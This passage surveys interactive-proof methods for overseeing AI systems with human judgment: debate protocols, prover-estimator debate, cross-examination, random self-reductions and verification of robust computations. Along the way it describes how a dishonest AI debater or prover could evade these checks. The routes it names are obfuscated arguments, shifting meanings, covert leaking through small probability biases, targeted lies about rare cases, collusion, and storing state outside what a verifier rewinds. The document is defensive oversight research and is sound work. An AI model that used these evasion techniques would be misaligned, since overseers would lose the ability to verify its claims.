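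They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two secret primes. Alice falsely claims it is prime. She splits the range of possible factors, which only needs to extend to the square root, at some number X and claims there is no factor below X and none above it. Exactly one of these claims is false. Bob can prove with a standard test that the number is not prime, so he knows Alice has made a mistake, but the protocol requires him to say which half contains the mistake. If he could always do this, he could keep halving the range and find the factor in about a thousand rounds, which would break the cryptography that relies on such numbers.

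The theorem is still true, since a debater with unlimited computing power would know which half to pick, but two debaters with ordinary computers will both be guessing. Barnes and Christiano call such an argument obfuscated. Checking steps at random doesn't help if only one in a million is wrong, and the judge cannot easily tell the argument from an honest one with a million correct steps.

The researchers do not think the RSA argument would fool a judge in practice, because Bob could explain that factoring is hard, so Alice's failure to find a factor means little. They were more worried by the physics questions in their experiments, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. A dishonest debater could choose a relevant-sounding subclaim that had about an even chance of being false if the main answer was wrong, and then build on it in the same way. After enough repetitions,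 some subclaims would be false, but neither side would know which. The researchers found they could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions in MA. MA is like NP, except that the machine checking the written proof may toss coins. The step from NP to PSPACE, which made debate look powerful, depends on debaters who can find any flaw that exists.

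In doubly-efficient debate, Bob can always find the flaw, because he can run the same explicit procedure and compare. Debaters may even propose a solution that is hard to find, as long as they supply an argument for it that people could check in full, given enough time. The human then checks only a few steps of the argument, though Alice has to produce all of them.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, first published in 2025, corrected in July 2026) presents a later protocol that is meant to defeat obfuscation while keeping the short, unpacked arguments. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only assigns a probability to each. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

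In the RSA example, Bob can give each of Alice's two claims a probability of 1/2. To win, Alice has to say that one of these probabilities is too high or too low and show that she is right. She can't, because she doesn't know where the factor is either. An error that neither side can find favors Bob here, whereas it favored Alice in the older protocol.

For this, Bob only needs probabilities that Alice cannot distinguish from the true ones, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that he can find them with computing effort comparable to hers. Their construction repeatedly plays Alice's strategy against itself, so her strategy must be fixed first. The guarantee also holds only on average over the questions asked, whereas Theorem 5.1 covers every input.

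This protection makes it harder for an honest Alice to win. Suppose her argument is correct and depends on 200 subclaims. If Bob gives each of them a probability of 99 percent and treats them as independent, the conclusion gets a probability of only 13 percent, but no single estimate is wrong enough for her to challenge. The theorem therefore guarantees her a win only if she can find at least one stable argument, meaning one where small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. If every efficient argument for a true claim is unstable, the protocol rejects the claim. Bob's protection against false claims does not depend on stability.

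The error in the first version was in its definition of stability, which used the probabilities of subclaims conditional on others. The corrected definition uses the probability of each subclaim by itself. Three researchers found and fixed the mistake and joined as authors. The result covers the problems whose "yes" and "no" answers both have proofs that a machine with access to human judgment can check in a given time. It relativizes because it treats human judgment as an arbitrary oracle.

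### Cross-examination and NEXP

Debaters can also cheat by making an ambiguous statement and choosing its meaning later. *Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on work at OpenAI in late 2019, introduced cross-examination as a remedy. The judge saves a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later question this copy, which hasn't seen the rest of the debate. Deleting the later messages from a language model's context has the same effect.

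Separate copies serve the same purpose as the second prover in MIP = NEXP, because a copy that sees only one question has to answer as if from a fixed table. Barnes and Christiano report that cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP if the debaters have unlimited power.

We can see why from the NEXP problem of satisfying an exponentially long list of clauses, each about three values X(b). Alice claims to have a solution. Bob names a clause that he says it violates, and the judge asks three copies of Alice for one of the three values each. If Alice's solution is correct, her answers satisfy any clause Bob names. If no solution exists, her table of answers violates some clause. Because Bob can name that clause, Alice does not have to encode her solution as a polynomial, unlike the provers in MIP = NEXP.

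This argument still works with an oracle if each query is short enough for the judge to make. The clauses then also describe the steps where the computation queries the oracle. If Bob disputes one of these steps, the judge gets the query from copies of Alice and sends it to the oracle.

The same idea improves doubly-efficient debate. Alice writes out all T steps, Bob points to an incorrect one, and the verifier reads only the parts relevant to that step. For oracle queries of l bits, the verifier's time is at most proportional to l log T, so it no longer depends on how much memory the computation uses.

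### How many bits must the judge read?

A judge who has to read an entire debate may not save much time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits that a judge must read from the question and the debate together. If a circuit with m gates can answer the question, log₂ m + 3 bits are enough, or 23 bits for a million gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob gives the number of a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads this number, which has log₂ m bits, and then one bit each for the gate's value and its two inputs.

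For a PSPACE problem, the debaters first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out every gate of the circuit the judge would have used to decide the debate, and Bob points to an error in what she wrote. Because the circuit has polynomial size, the judge reads only O(log n) bits. Conversely, every problem decidable with O(log n) reads belongs to PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a short piece of advice for each input length. The proof uses no polynomials or randomness.

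Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that an input of a million bits requires only around 20 reads. Twenty is the minimum for any question whose answer depends on every bit of the input. The limit their method guarantees is somewhat higher if the judge's circuit is larger than the input, for example 43 reads if the number of gates is the square of the number of input bits.

Oracles increase this count. To check a step that asks for a human judgment, the judge must know the question, so a question of l bits adds about l reads. No protocol can avoid this in general. Twenty reads can return only 2²⁰ different sequences of bits, so a judge who asks the oracle one question per debate can ask at most about a million different questions across all possible debates. If the questions are 100 bits long, the judge can never ask nearly all of the 10³⁰ possible questions, and changing the oracle's answer to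 one of these could not affect the verdict. The logarithmic bound therefore relativizes only if questions are very short or if reading a whole question counts as one read. The paper lists the effect of human-value oracles on the number of reads among its open problems. It also assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power.

### Competing provers with algebra

Theorists studied competing provers long before anyone proposed AI debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in their prover-estimator paper, trace the idea, under different names, to 1981 work by Ashok Chandra and his co-authors. Some of the later results depend on algebra.

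In 1993 Anne Condon, Joan Feigenbaum, Carsten Lund and Peter Shor introduced probabilistically checkable debate systems, which add an opponent to probabilistically checkable proofs. They proved that every PSPACE problem has a debate that a verifier can judge by tossing about log n coins and reading a constant number of the debate's bits. Their proof builds on the algebraic methods behind the PCP theorem. The constant excludes reads of the input, which the verifier may read in full. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count those reads too, and show that even a judge that tosses coins needs at least log₂ n − 3 reads for any function that depends on all n input bits.

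The constant bound fails for some oracles, for the same reason as the logarithmic one. A verifier that tosses about log n coins and reads a constant number of bits can make only polynomially many distinct oracle queries across all debates and coin tosses. It therefore cannot decide whether there is an n-bit string to which the oracle answers "yes", even though a debater could name such a string.

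Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian used algebra to shorten debates. In the simple model of Irving and colleagues, a debate with a fixed number of turns reaches only one level of the polynomial hierarchy. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Feige and Kilian's 1997 protocols handle PSPACE in fewer rounds than ordinary interactive proofs can, but use techniques that do not relativize. Algebra can reduce the number of rounds or the number of bits read in a debate, but debate can reach PSPACE without it.

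### What a winning debater can still do

These theorems are about whether the right side wins. Holland and colleagues ask what else a debater can achieve while winning. In their example, a debater correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but selects its evidence to suggest that neglected maintenance is to blame, though nobody asked about the cause.

A simpler case shows how correct answers can carry extra information. A program has to find a marked entry in a list, and it returns one at random. Three quarters of the marked entries are in one half of the list, either the first or the second. The program's answer is correct in both cases, but someone who sees it can guess which half has more marked entries and be right with probability 3/4.

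Holland and colleagues apply this to the protocol for varying judgments, where Alice states a probability in every round. The verifier estimates these probabilities from samples, so it has to tolerate small errors in Alice's numbers. Alice can therefore add a small amount Δ to every probability to signal one answer to a hidden yes-or-no question and subtract it to signal the other. If Δ stays within a limit that depends on K, this changes her chance of winning by little more than one percentage point. Over T rounds, the leaked information grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until it covers a constant fraction of the hidden answer. For K = 1, the limit on Δ is 1/2,400, so the leak becomes substantial after roughly six million rounds, up to a constant factor that the theorem leaves open.

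A partial remedy is to let Bob challenge the average of Alice's deviations over the last W rounds. A steady bias shows up in this average even when it is too small to notice in one round. Alice wins with probability at most 1/150 if her bias is at least 1/(d√W), where d is about 150K, and with probability at least 3/5 if she has no bias. The verifier must do more work as W grows, and the theorem covers only this way of leaking information.

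The leak depends on the tolerance for error. In sum-check, the statement and the verifier's random numbers determine every polynomial that an honest prover sends, so the prover can choose nothing except perhaps the prime. The midpoints in deterministic debate are also fixed. Alice can choose between answers when the protocol has to accept ones that are only approximately right.

### The results side by side

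In the table, "unbounded" means that the theorem sets no limit on the honest side's computing power.

| Result | What it covers | Use of algebra | Relativizes? | Honest side's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP = PSPACE | PSPACE, one prover | arithmetization | no | up to PSPACE power |
| MIP = NEXP | NEXP, two separated provers | arithmetization and low-degree tests | no | unbounded |
| PCP theorem | NP, constant number of proof bits read | low-degree polynomials, far less in Dinur's proof | no | polynomial, given a solution |
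| DEBATE = PSPACE | PSPACE | none | yes | up to PSPACE power |
| Doubly-efficient debate (Theorem 5.1) | T steps with S bits of memory | none | yes | about T log T |
| Doubly-efficient debate with varying judgments | T steps, sensitivity K | none | yes | about K²T log T |
| Prover-estimator debate | claims with efficiently checkable proofs of "yes" and "no" and a stable argument | none | yes | for the estimator, comparable to its opponent's |
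| Debate with cross-examination | every problem in NEXP | none | yes, for queries the judge can make | unbounded |
| Debate query complexity | PSPACE/poly, about log n bits read | none | only for very short queries, or if each counts as one read | unbounded |
| Probabilistically checkable debate | PSPACE, constant number of debate bits read | methods of the PCP theorem | no | unbounded |
| Feige and Kilian's short games | PSPACE in few rounds | yes | the proof does not | unbounded |

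## What do questions of human judgment lack, and what can stand in for it?

The permanent can be checked because it has two properties. Its values at random matrices determine its value at any matrix, so a user can turn a program that is usually right into one that is reliable everywhere. It also has an explicit formula, so a verifier can reduce a claim about a large matrix to one it can check by direct computation. As far as anyone knows, a question such as "Is this contract fair?" has neither property.

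A problem can have one property without the other. A verifier can turn the explicit rule for checking a 3-coloring into a polynomial, but deciding whether a graph has a 3-coloring probably has no random self-reduction of the simplest kind. Conversely, a black box may compute a low-degree polynomial that nobody can write down. A user who knows only a bound on the degree can still correct the box's occasional errors by querying it at points on random lines.

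### Honest about most contracts

Suppose an AI adviser tells people whether contracts are fair. Experts check a large random sample of its answers and conclude that it is honest about all but one contract in 10,000. This gives little assurance about any particular contract. If the adviser lies only about contracts from one company, it misleads every customer of that company who asks.

With the permanent, the user would ask about random matrices instead, so rare lies would seldom affect the result. Nobody knows how to write contracts that would allow this. The user would need other contracts whose fairness determines the fairness of the first, and each one alone would have to look like a random contract, so that the adviser could not tell which company the user was asking about.

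Rephrasing the question does not achieve this. A user can change the names, translate the text or ask about one section at a time, which may expose careless errors that depend on the wording. But every version still contains the same terms, and an adviser that recognizes them can lie consistently about all the versions. Feigenbaum and Fortnow allow the questions in a random self-reduction to follow any distribution, as long as each question's distribution depends only on the length of the original input. Rephrased contracts fail this condition because their distribution depends on what the original contract says.

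### Why NP-complete problems probably lack this property too

An exact definition would not be enough to close this gap. Deciding whether a graph has a 3-coloring is a precisely defined problem, yet it has no nonadaptive random self-reduction (one that fixes all its questions before receiving any answers) unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Feigenbaum and Fortnow prove this by showing that such a reduction would let a prover establish "no" answers as well as "yes" answers.

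Suppose a reduction could decide whether a given graph has a 3-coloring from the answers for ten random graphs. A prover wants to show that a graph has no 3-coloring. The verifier generates the reduction's ten questions 9,000 times with fresh coin tosses and sends the tosses to the prover. The prover answers all 90,000 questions and supplies a coloring with every "yes", so it can lie only by answering "no" for a graph that has a 3-coloring.

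To detect such denials, the verifier needs to be told, for each of the ten positions in the reduction, what fraction of the graphs there have a coloring. These fractions, given as advice, are the same for every starting graph of a given size, because the distribution of each question depends only on the size. The verifier counts the "yes" answers at each position and rejects if any count is 600 or more below the number expected from the advice.

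If the starting graph has a coloring, the prover must lie at least once in essentially every run, since true answers would almost always give the right result. That makes at least 9,000 lies, so at least 900 of them concern the same position. The prover can stay within the allowed shortfall of 600 only if chance produced over 300 more colorable graphs at that position than expected. Such an excess is more than six standard deviations and has probability at most e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion. For k questions instead of ten, the proof uses 9k³ runs and the bound is e⁻²ᵏ.

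The counting works only for nonadaptive reductions. If later questions depend on earlier answers, one false "no" can change which graphs come next, so the advice no longer predicts how many of them have colorings. Feigenbaum and Fortnow also extend the theorem to higher levels of the hierarchy. If a complete problem for level i has a nonadaptive random self-reduction, the hierarchy collapses to level i + 2.

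Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan strengthened the result for NP in 2003 (journal version 2006). Their theorem is about self-correctors, which turn any program that is right on most inputs into one that is right on every input. The corrector's questions may reveal the input, as rephrased contracts do, and "most inputs" can be measured under any distribution that an efficient procedure can generate. Even so, a nonadaptive self-corrector for an NP-complete problem would collapse the hierarchy to its third level. Their theorem also leaves open whether adaptive correctors exist.

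Difficulty alone doesn't explain why NP-complete problems are not known to have random self-reductions, because some harder problems have them. Feigenbaum and Fortnow construct adaptive random self-reductions for the hardest problems in PP. Answers to PP's majority questions are enough to find exact counts, and these counts can be expressed as values of low-degree polynomials.

In 2002 (journal version 2007), Trevisan and Salil Vadhan constructed a PSPACE-complete problem with both a random self-reduction and a downward self-reduction. Its questions are about the values of the polynomials in the proof of IP = PSPACE. For example, the formula "x and y are equal" has the polynomial xy + (1 − x)(1 − y). At x = 7, this polynomial is −6 when y = 0 and 7 when y = 1, so the polynomial for "for all y, x and y are equal" has the value −6 · 7 = −42. Each value can thus be computed from values of a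 simpler polynomial, and the low degree makes it possible to correct errors along random lines. Most of the questions concern points like x = 7, where the formula has no logical meaning but its polynomial still defines an answer. For contracts, no formula defines the answers to such extra questions.

If the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, these theorems rule out a general nonadaptive method of random self-reduction that works for every problem with an exact definition. They do not prove that judgments of fairness lack a random self-reduction. Fairness is not a formal problem, and if it were, it might be one of the harder problems that have one.

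### What has a formula, and what a proof about it leaves out

Much of what AI systems produce does follow explicit rules. A computer program runs in fixed steps. A formal proof is correct if a small program with known code accepts it. A neural network computes its output using additions, multiplications and a few simple functions. The algebraic protocols work for all of these and need only one prover.

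*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) lists cryptographic proofs that a training run followed its stated procedure and proofs that a neural network produced a given output, the latter for networks up to the size of large language models. It also lists OATH, a system that certifies that a model's decisions are fair. These methods require someone to write what is being checked as an ordinary computation.

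A proof of this kind establishes that a model with specific weights classified a contract as fair, but the contract may still be unfair. A formal proof shows that a theorem follows from the axioms, but the theorem may not express what its author meant. A verified program meets its specification, which may omit something the user needed. It is easy to calculate whether two groups of applicants have equal approval rates, but somebody still has to judge whether equal rates are the right standard of fairness for that decision.

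A neural network trained to predict human verdicts could also replace the human judge. The network has a formula, so a single prover could prove the result of a million verdicts at once. But the proof would establish only what the network outputs. If the prover has found contracts that the network wrongly approves, it can also prove that the network approves them.

### When the judge is a polynomial

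Chen and colleagues assume that the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial O, and that both parties can query O at any point of a finite field. The verifier then needs only one query, however the computation uses the answers.

1. The prover runs the computation. It finds a polynomial G for which G(1) is the first question, G(2) the second, and so on. It also finds the polynomial F that equals O(G(x)) for every x, so F(1), F(2) and so on are the answers.
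2. The prover commits to G and F by sending a short string for each, which fixes the polynomial without writing it out.
3. It proves that the computation gives the claimed result if its questions are G(1), G(2), … and the replies are F(1), F(2), ….
4. The verifier draws a random point u. The prover reveals G(u) and F(u) and proves that they match its commitments. The verifier queries O at G(u) and rejects if the reply differs from F(u).

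Suppose O(z) is z² + 1 modulo 101, and the computation queries O at 3 and then at 7. The true answers are 10 and 50. The prover can take G(x) = 4x − 1, which is 3 at x = 1 and 7 at x = 2, so F(x) = O(G(x)) = 16x² − 8x + 2. To pass off 51 as the second answer, it might instead commit to 16x² − 7x + 1, which is 10 at x = 1 and 51 at x = 2. The verifier draws u = 5. The prover reveals G(5) = 19 and the value 366, which is 63 modulo 101. The verifier rejects because O(19) is 362, which is 59 modulo 101. Any false polynomial of degree at most 2 has at most a 2/101 chance of passing.

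The claim in step 3 does not involve the oracle, so Joe Kilian's argument system for ordinary computations can handle it. The prover must commit before it learns u. Otherwise, it could reveal a different question and its true answer. The commitments and Kilian's system both rely on cryptography, so the protocol is sound only against provers with limited computing power. For a computation of a million steps and an oracle of degree 100, a false F has degree at most 10⁸. In a field with 2¹²⁸ elements, it passes the random check with probability below 10⁻³⁰.

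This protocol suits a stored database better than a human judge. In the example, the verifier needed a value at 19, a point the computation never queried. The honest prover needs many more such values, since finding F can take as many queries as its degree. A person cannot supply these values, because a mixture of two questions about contracts is not itself a question about a contract. Chen and colleagues present the protocol as a first step toward oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

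### When the verdict survives some wrong answers

Their other protocols work with any oracle but require the computation to be robust, meaning that its result stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose 1,000 readers judge a document, 700 of them approve, and the result is whether more than half approve. Changing 199 answers still leaves 501 approvals, so with these votes the computation is robust for the fraction ε = 0.199. To make the verifier accept the opposite result, a prover has to misreport at least 200 answers. The probability that twenty random checks would all miss them is about 1 percent.

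In the PCP theorem, the encoding ensures that any proof offered for a false statement has errors in many places. A robust computation has this property without encoding, because a few wrong answers cannot produce a false result. But the verifier also needs a guarantee that the prover's list of answers leads to the claimed result and does not change once the checks begin.

The simplest protocol secures both with cryptography. The prover writes down every question and answer and compresses the list with a hash tree. It hashes the entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one short string remains. It sends this string and uses Kilian's system to prove that it knows a list with this hash, and that the computation, given the listed answers, would ask the listed questions and produce the claimed result. The verifier then picks 2/ε entries at random, which is 20 entries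 for ε = 0.1. The prover reveals them with the hashes that tie them to the string, about 20 hashes per entry for a list of a million. The verifier asks the oracle the revealed questions and rejects if any answer differs. If more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, the probability that every check misses them is below 14 percent, and repeating the exchange lowers it further.

Chen and colleagues also give two protocols that need no cryptography and hold against provers with unlimited computing power. Both build on interactive proofs of proximity, which Guy Rothblum, Vadhan and Avi Wigderson introduced in 2013. In such a proof, the verifier reads a long input in only a few places and rejects if the input is *far* from every acceptable one. Here the input is the true list of questions and answers. If the prover's claim is false, robustness implies that every list that would support the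 claim differs from the true list in more than a fraction ε of places.

The verifier doesn't have the true list, so it asks the prover for the few entries it needs and checks the answers with the oracle. If the questions do not depend on earlier answers, computing them requires no oracle, and the prover can use the 2008 protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum to prove that it reported them correctly.

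This is not enough if some questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose a review first asks which records are relevant and then whether those records show a violation. The final result may be robust even though the list of second-stage questions is not. A prover could start from slightly different first-stage answers each time the verifier asks how a second-stage question arose. Chen and colleagues therefore have the prover send a checksum of each stage at the start. The checksums come from an error-correcting code, and no two lists close to the same true list share a checksum, so the prover has to keep to a single list. With d stages, the verifier needs about d/ε oracle questions, up to smaller factors.

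Avoiding cryptography increases the verifier's other work. Its running time includes a term proportional to ε times the number of oracle questions in the computation times the computation's depth. With a million questions and ε = 0.1, this term is 100,000 times the depth. A computation that tolerates 10 percent of wrong answers also tolerates 0.1 percent, so the verifier can use ε = 0.001 instead. This reduces the term to 1,000 times the depth, but increases the number of questions the verifier asks the oracle from about ten to about a thousand. If the oracle is a person and the rest is computer time, the larger ε is usually better.

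### Rewinding the prover

When the prover is an AI model running on the verifier's machine, the verifier can save the model's complete state and restore it later. Guan and colleagues use this in place of cryptographic commitments and call the result a rewindable interactive proof. The prover computes an encoded record of the whole computation, including all the oracle's answers, but does not send it. The verifier saves the prover's state at that point, asks for one entry, then restores the state and asks for another. Since the prover does not remember the earlier questions, its replies amount to a table fixed in advance.

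The second prover in MIP = NEXP and the separate copies of a debater in cross-examination serve the same purpose. However, a second prover usually confirms only one answer per run, so a single run often misses a lie. Rewinding avoids this problem because every reply comes from the same saved state. The prover's work is proportional to the size of the computation. The verifier reads the description of the computation once, and the rest of its work grows with the input, the output and 1/ε, but hardly at all with the number of oracle answers.

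The guarantee fails if the prover can store anything that the verifier does not rewind. A model with access to a network drive or to another running copy could save the verifier's earlier questions there. The saved state must also include the prover's source of random numbers. Guan and colleagues do not count the work of saving and restoring, although restoring a real model means copying its state, and their protocol does this before every question about the record.

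They tested the protocol on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The oracle was a classifier that takes only six nonzero pixels of an image as input and outputs whether they show a given digit. It classified 59.4 percent of random six-pixel views correctly. The computation queried the classifier on many random views of one image and output whether it identified the digit in more than half of them.

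| Views in the computation | Median oracle queries by the verifier | Verifier's time compared with direct evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁸ = 256 | 76 | 6,976 times as long |
| 2¹⁶ = 65,536 | 76 | 46 times as long |
| 2²² ≈ 4.2 million | 76 | 1.17 times as long |
| 2²⁶ ≈ 67 million | 80 | 0.12 times as long |

The median number of queries stayed between 74 and 80 across all sizes, with a soundness error of at most 2⁻⁴⁰, less than one in a trillion. The number is stable because it depends only on ε, whose median was between 0.30 and 0.32. If more than 31 percent of the recorded answers are wrong, the probability that 77 random checks all miss them is below 2⁻⁴¹. At the larger sizes, the prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation, which here only meant looking up stored answers. Guan and colleagues expect the protocol to compare more favorably when each answer is hard to obtain.

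The test measured resource use with honest provers, so the evidence that the protocol resists cheating comes from the proof. Its 50 images were selected because their 256-view computations gave the right answer with ε of at least 1/8. Guan and colleagues add the more basic caveat that, for a majority like this one, the verifier could sample about as many views itself without a prover. With ε = 0.31, at least 81 percent or at most 19 percent of the views support the digit. By a standard bound, the majority among 115 random views is wrong with a probability below 2⁻⁴⁰.

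The protocol becomes useful when the computation processes the answers further. A review might involve judging which of 100,000 records are relevant and then running a long statistical program on the relevant ones. A sample of judgments would not give the program's output, but the protocol can prove that the output is correct. The experiment does not show whether computations of this kind are robust.

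### When is human judgment robust?

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement. People make mistakes, so a result that changes when a few of their answers change does not mean much. They suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Turning this idea into a theory is a problem they leave open.

Mistakes by human judges are usually scattered, though, while a dishonest prover can choose which answers to falsify. Chen and colleagues' opening example is a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct. Suppose it has 1,000 passages and 11 judges assess each one. If each judge errs independently 5 percent of the time, the chance that the majority is wrong about even one passage is below 1 percent. Yet a prover can hide one bad passage by falsifying at most 6 of the 11,000 answers. To have a 99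 percent chance of finding at least one of those six, the verifier must check more than half of the answers. Adding judges for each passage does not help, because the total number of answers grows as fast as the number the prover has to falsify.

If 300 of the 1,000 passages are bad, however, hiding them would require lying about nearly a third of the contract. Spot checks are good at finding such widespread faults. They are also enough for questions such as "Are most of these summaries accurate?", unless the share of accurate ones is close to half. But people often care about fragile results, which depend on a single fact, such as an allergy in a medical record or a clause that lets one side cancel at any time.

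The verifier also has to know how robust the computation is. Chen and colleagues require robustness on every input, which even a majority vote lacks when the votes are nearly tied. Guan and colleagues require it only on the input in question, but the verifier needs a value of ε to decide how many answers to check. In the MNIST test, they calculated ε from the complete set of answers, which would require a verifier to make the very queries it is trying to avoid. If the assumed ε is too large, the protocol still runs normally but may accept a false result.

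An honest prover may also have trouble passing the verifier's checks. In these protocols, the prover queries the oracle for every answer in the computation, and the verifier rejects at the first mismatch. An AI system would more likely predict what people would say, since asking them everything would defeat the purpose. If it predicts each answer correctly 98 percent of the time, it has only about a 21 percent chance of passing 77 checks. The verifier could allow a few mismatches if it made more checks. People also give different answers on different days, whereas the oracle in these theorems is a fixed function.

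### What each route takes for granted

Another way around the impossibility results is to trust whoever supplies the answers. Chiesa and colleagues let the oracle attach a digital signature to each answer. The prover collects the signed answers and proves that they lead to the claimed result. This works for every computation, robust or not, and can also hide confidential data from the verifier, which was their main aim. It saves the verifier time but does not reduce the number of human judgments, because a person must give and sign every answer the computation uses.

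| Route | What has to be true | Verifier's questions to the judge | Needs cryptography? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | a debater on the true side argues well | at most one in the basic version | no |
| Low-degree oracle | the judge's answers follow a polynomial that both parties can query at any point | one | yes |
| Robust computation, hash tree | a false result needs more than a fraction ε of wrong answers | about 2/ε | yes |
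| Robust computation, proofs of proximity | the same | about d/ε for d stages, up to smaller factors | no |
| Robust computation, rewinding | the same, and the prover has no memory outside the saved state | about 1/ε, times a factor for the error | no |
| Signed answers | the judge signs only genuine answers and keeps the key secret | none, but the prover needs every answer signed | yes |

Debate relies on two AI models having equal abilities and the right incentives, with one of them telling the truth. Chen and colleagues doubt that this will reliably be the case. Their own protocols and the rewindable ones allow the prover to have any intentions, but they restrict the question or the judge. Avoiding cryptography may also matter more as AI systems improve. Guan and colleagues cite a recent AI-discovered attack on elliptic-curve cryptography that is reportedly much faster, though the result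 is still under review.

Debate and random checks fail in different cases. If one of a contract's 1,000 passages is bad, random checks will probably miss it, but an honest debater can point to it, and the judge needs to read only that passage. Debate gives no protection if the two debaters collude, but spot checks of a robust computation still work. An overseer might therefore run a debate about individual flaws and also check a random sample of answers.

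All of these routes still require an explicit written procedure for choosing which questions to put to the judge and combining the answers, even if the judgments themselves come from a black box. If nobody knows how to break a task down this way, there is no computation to prove anything about. Chen and colleagues list this case among their open questions and note that it includes training an AI system to do something its overseers cannot do themselves.
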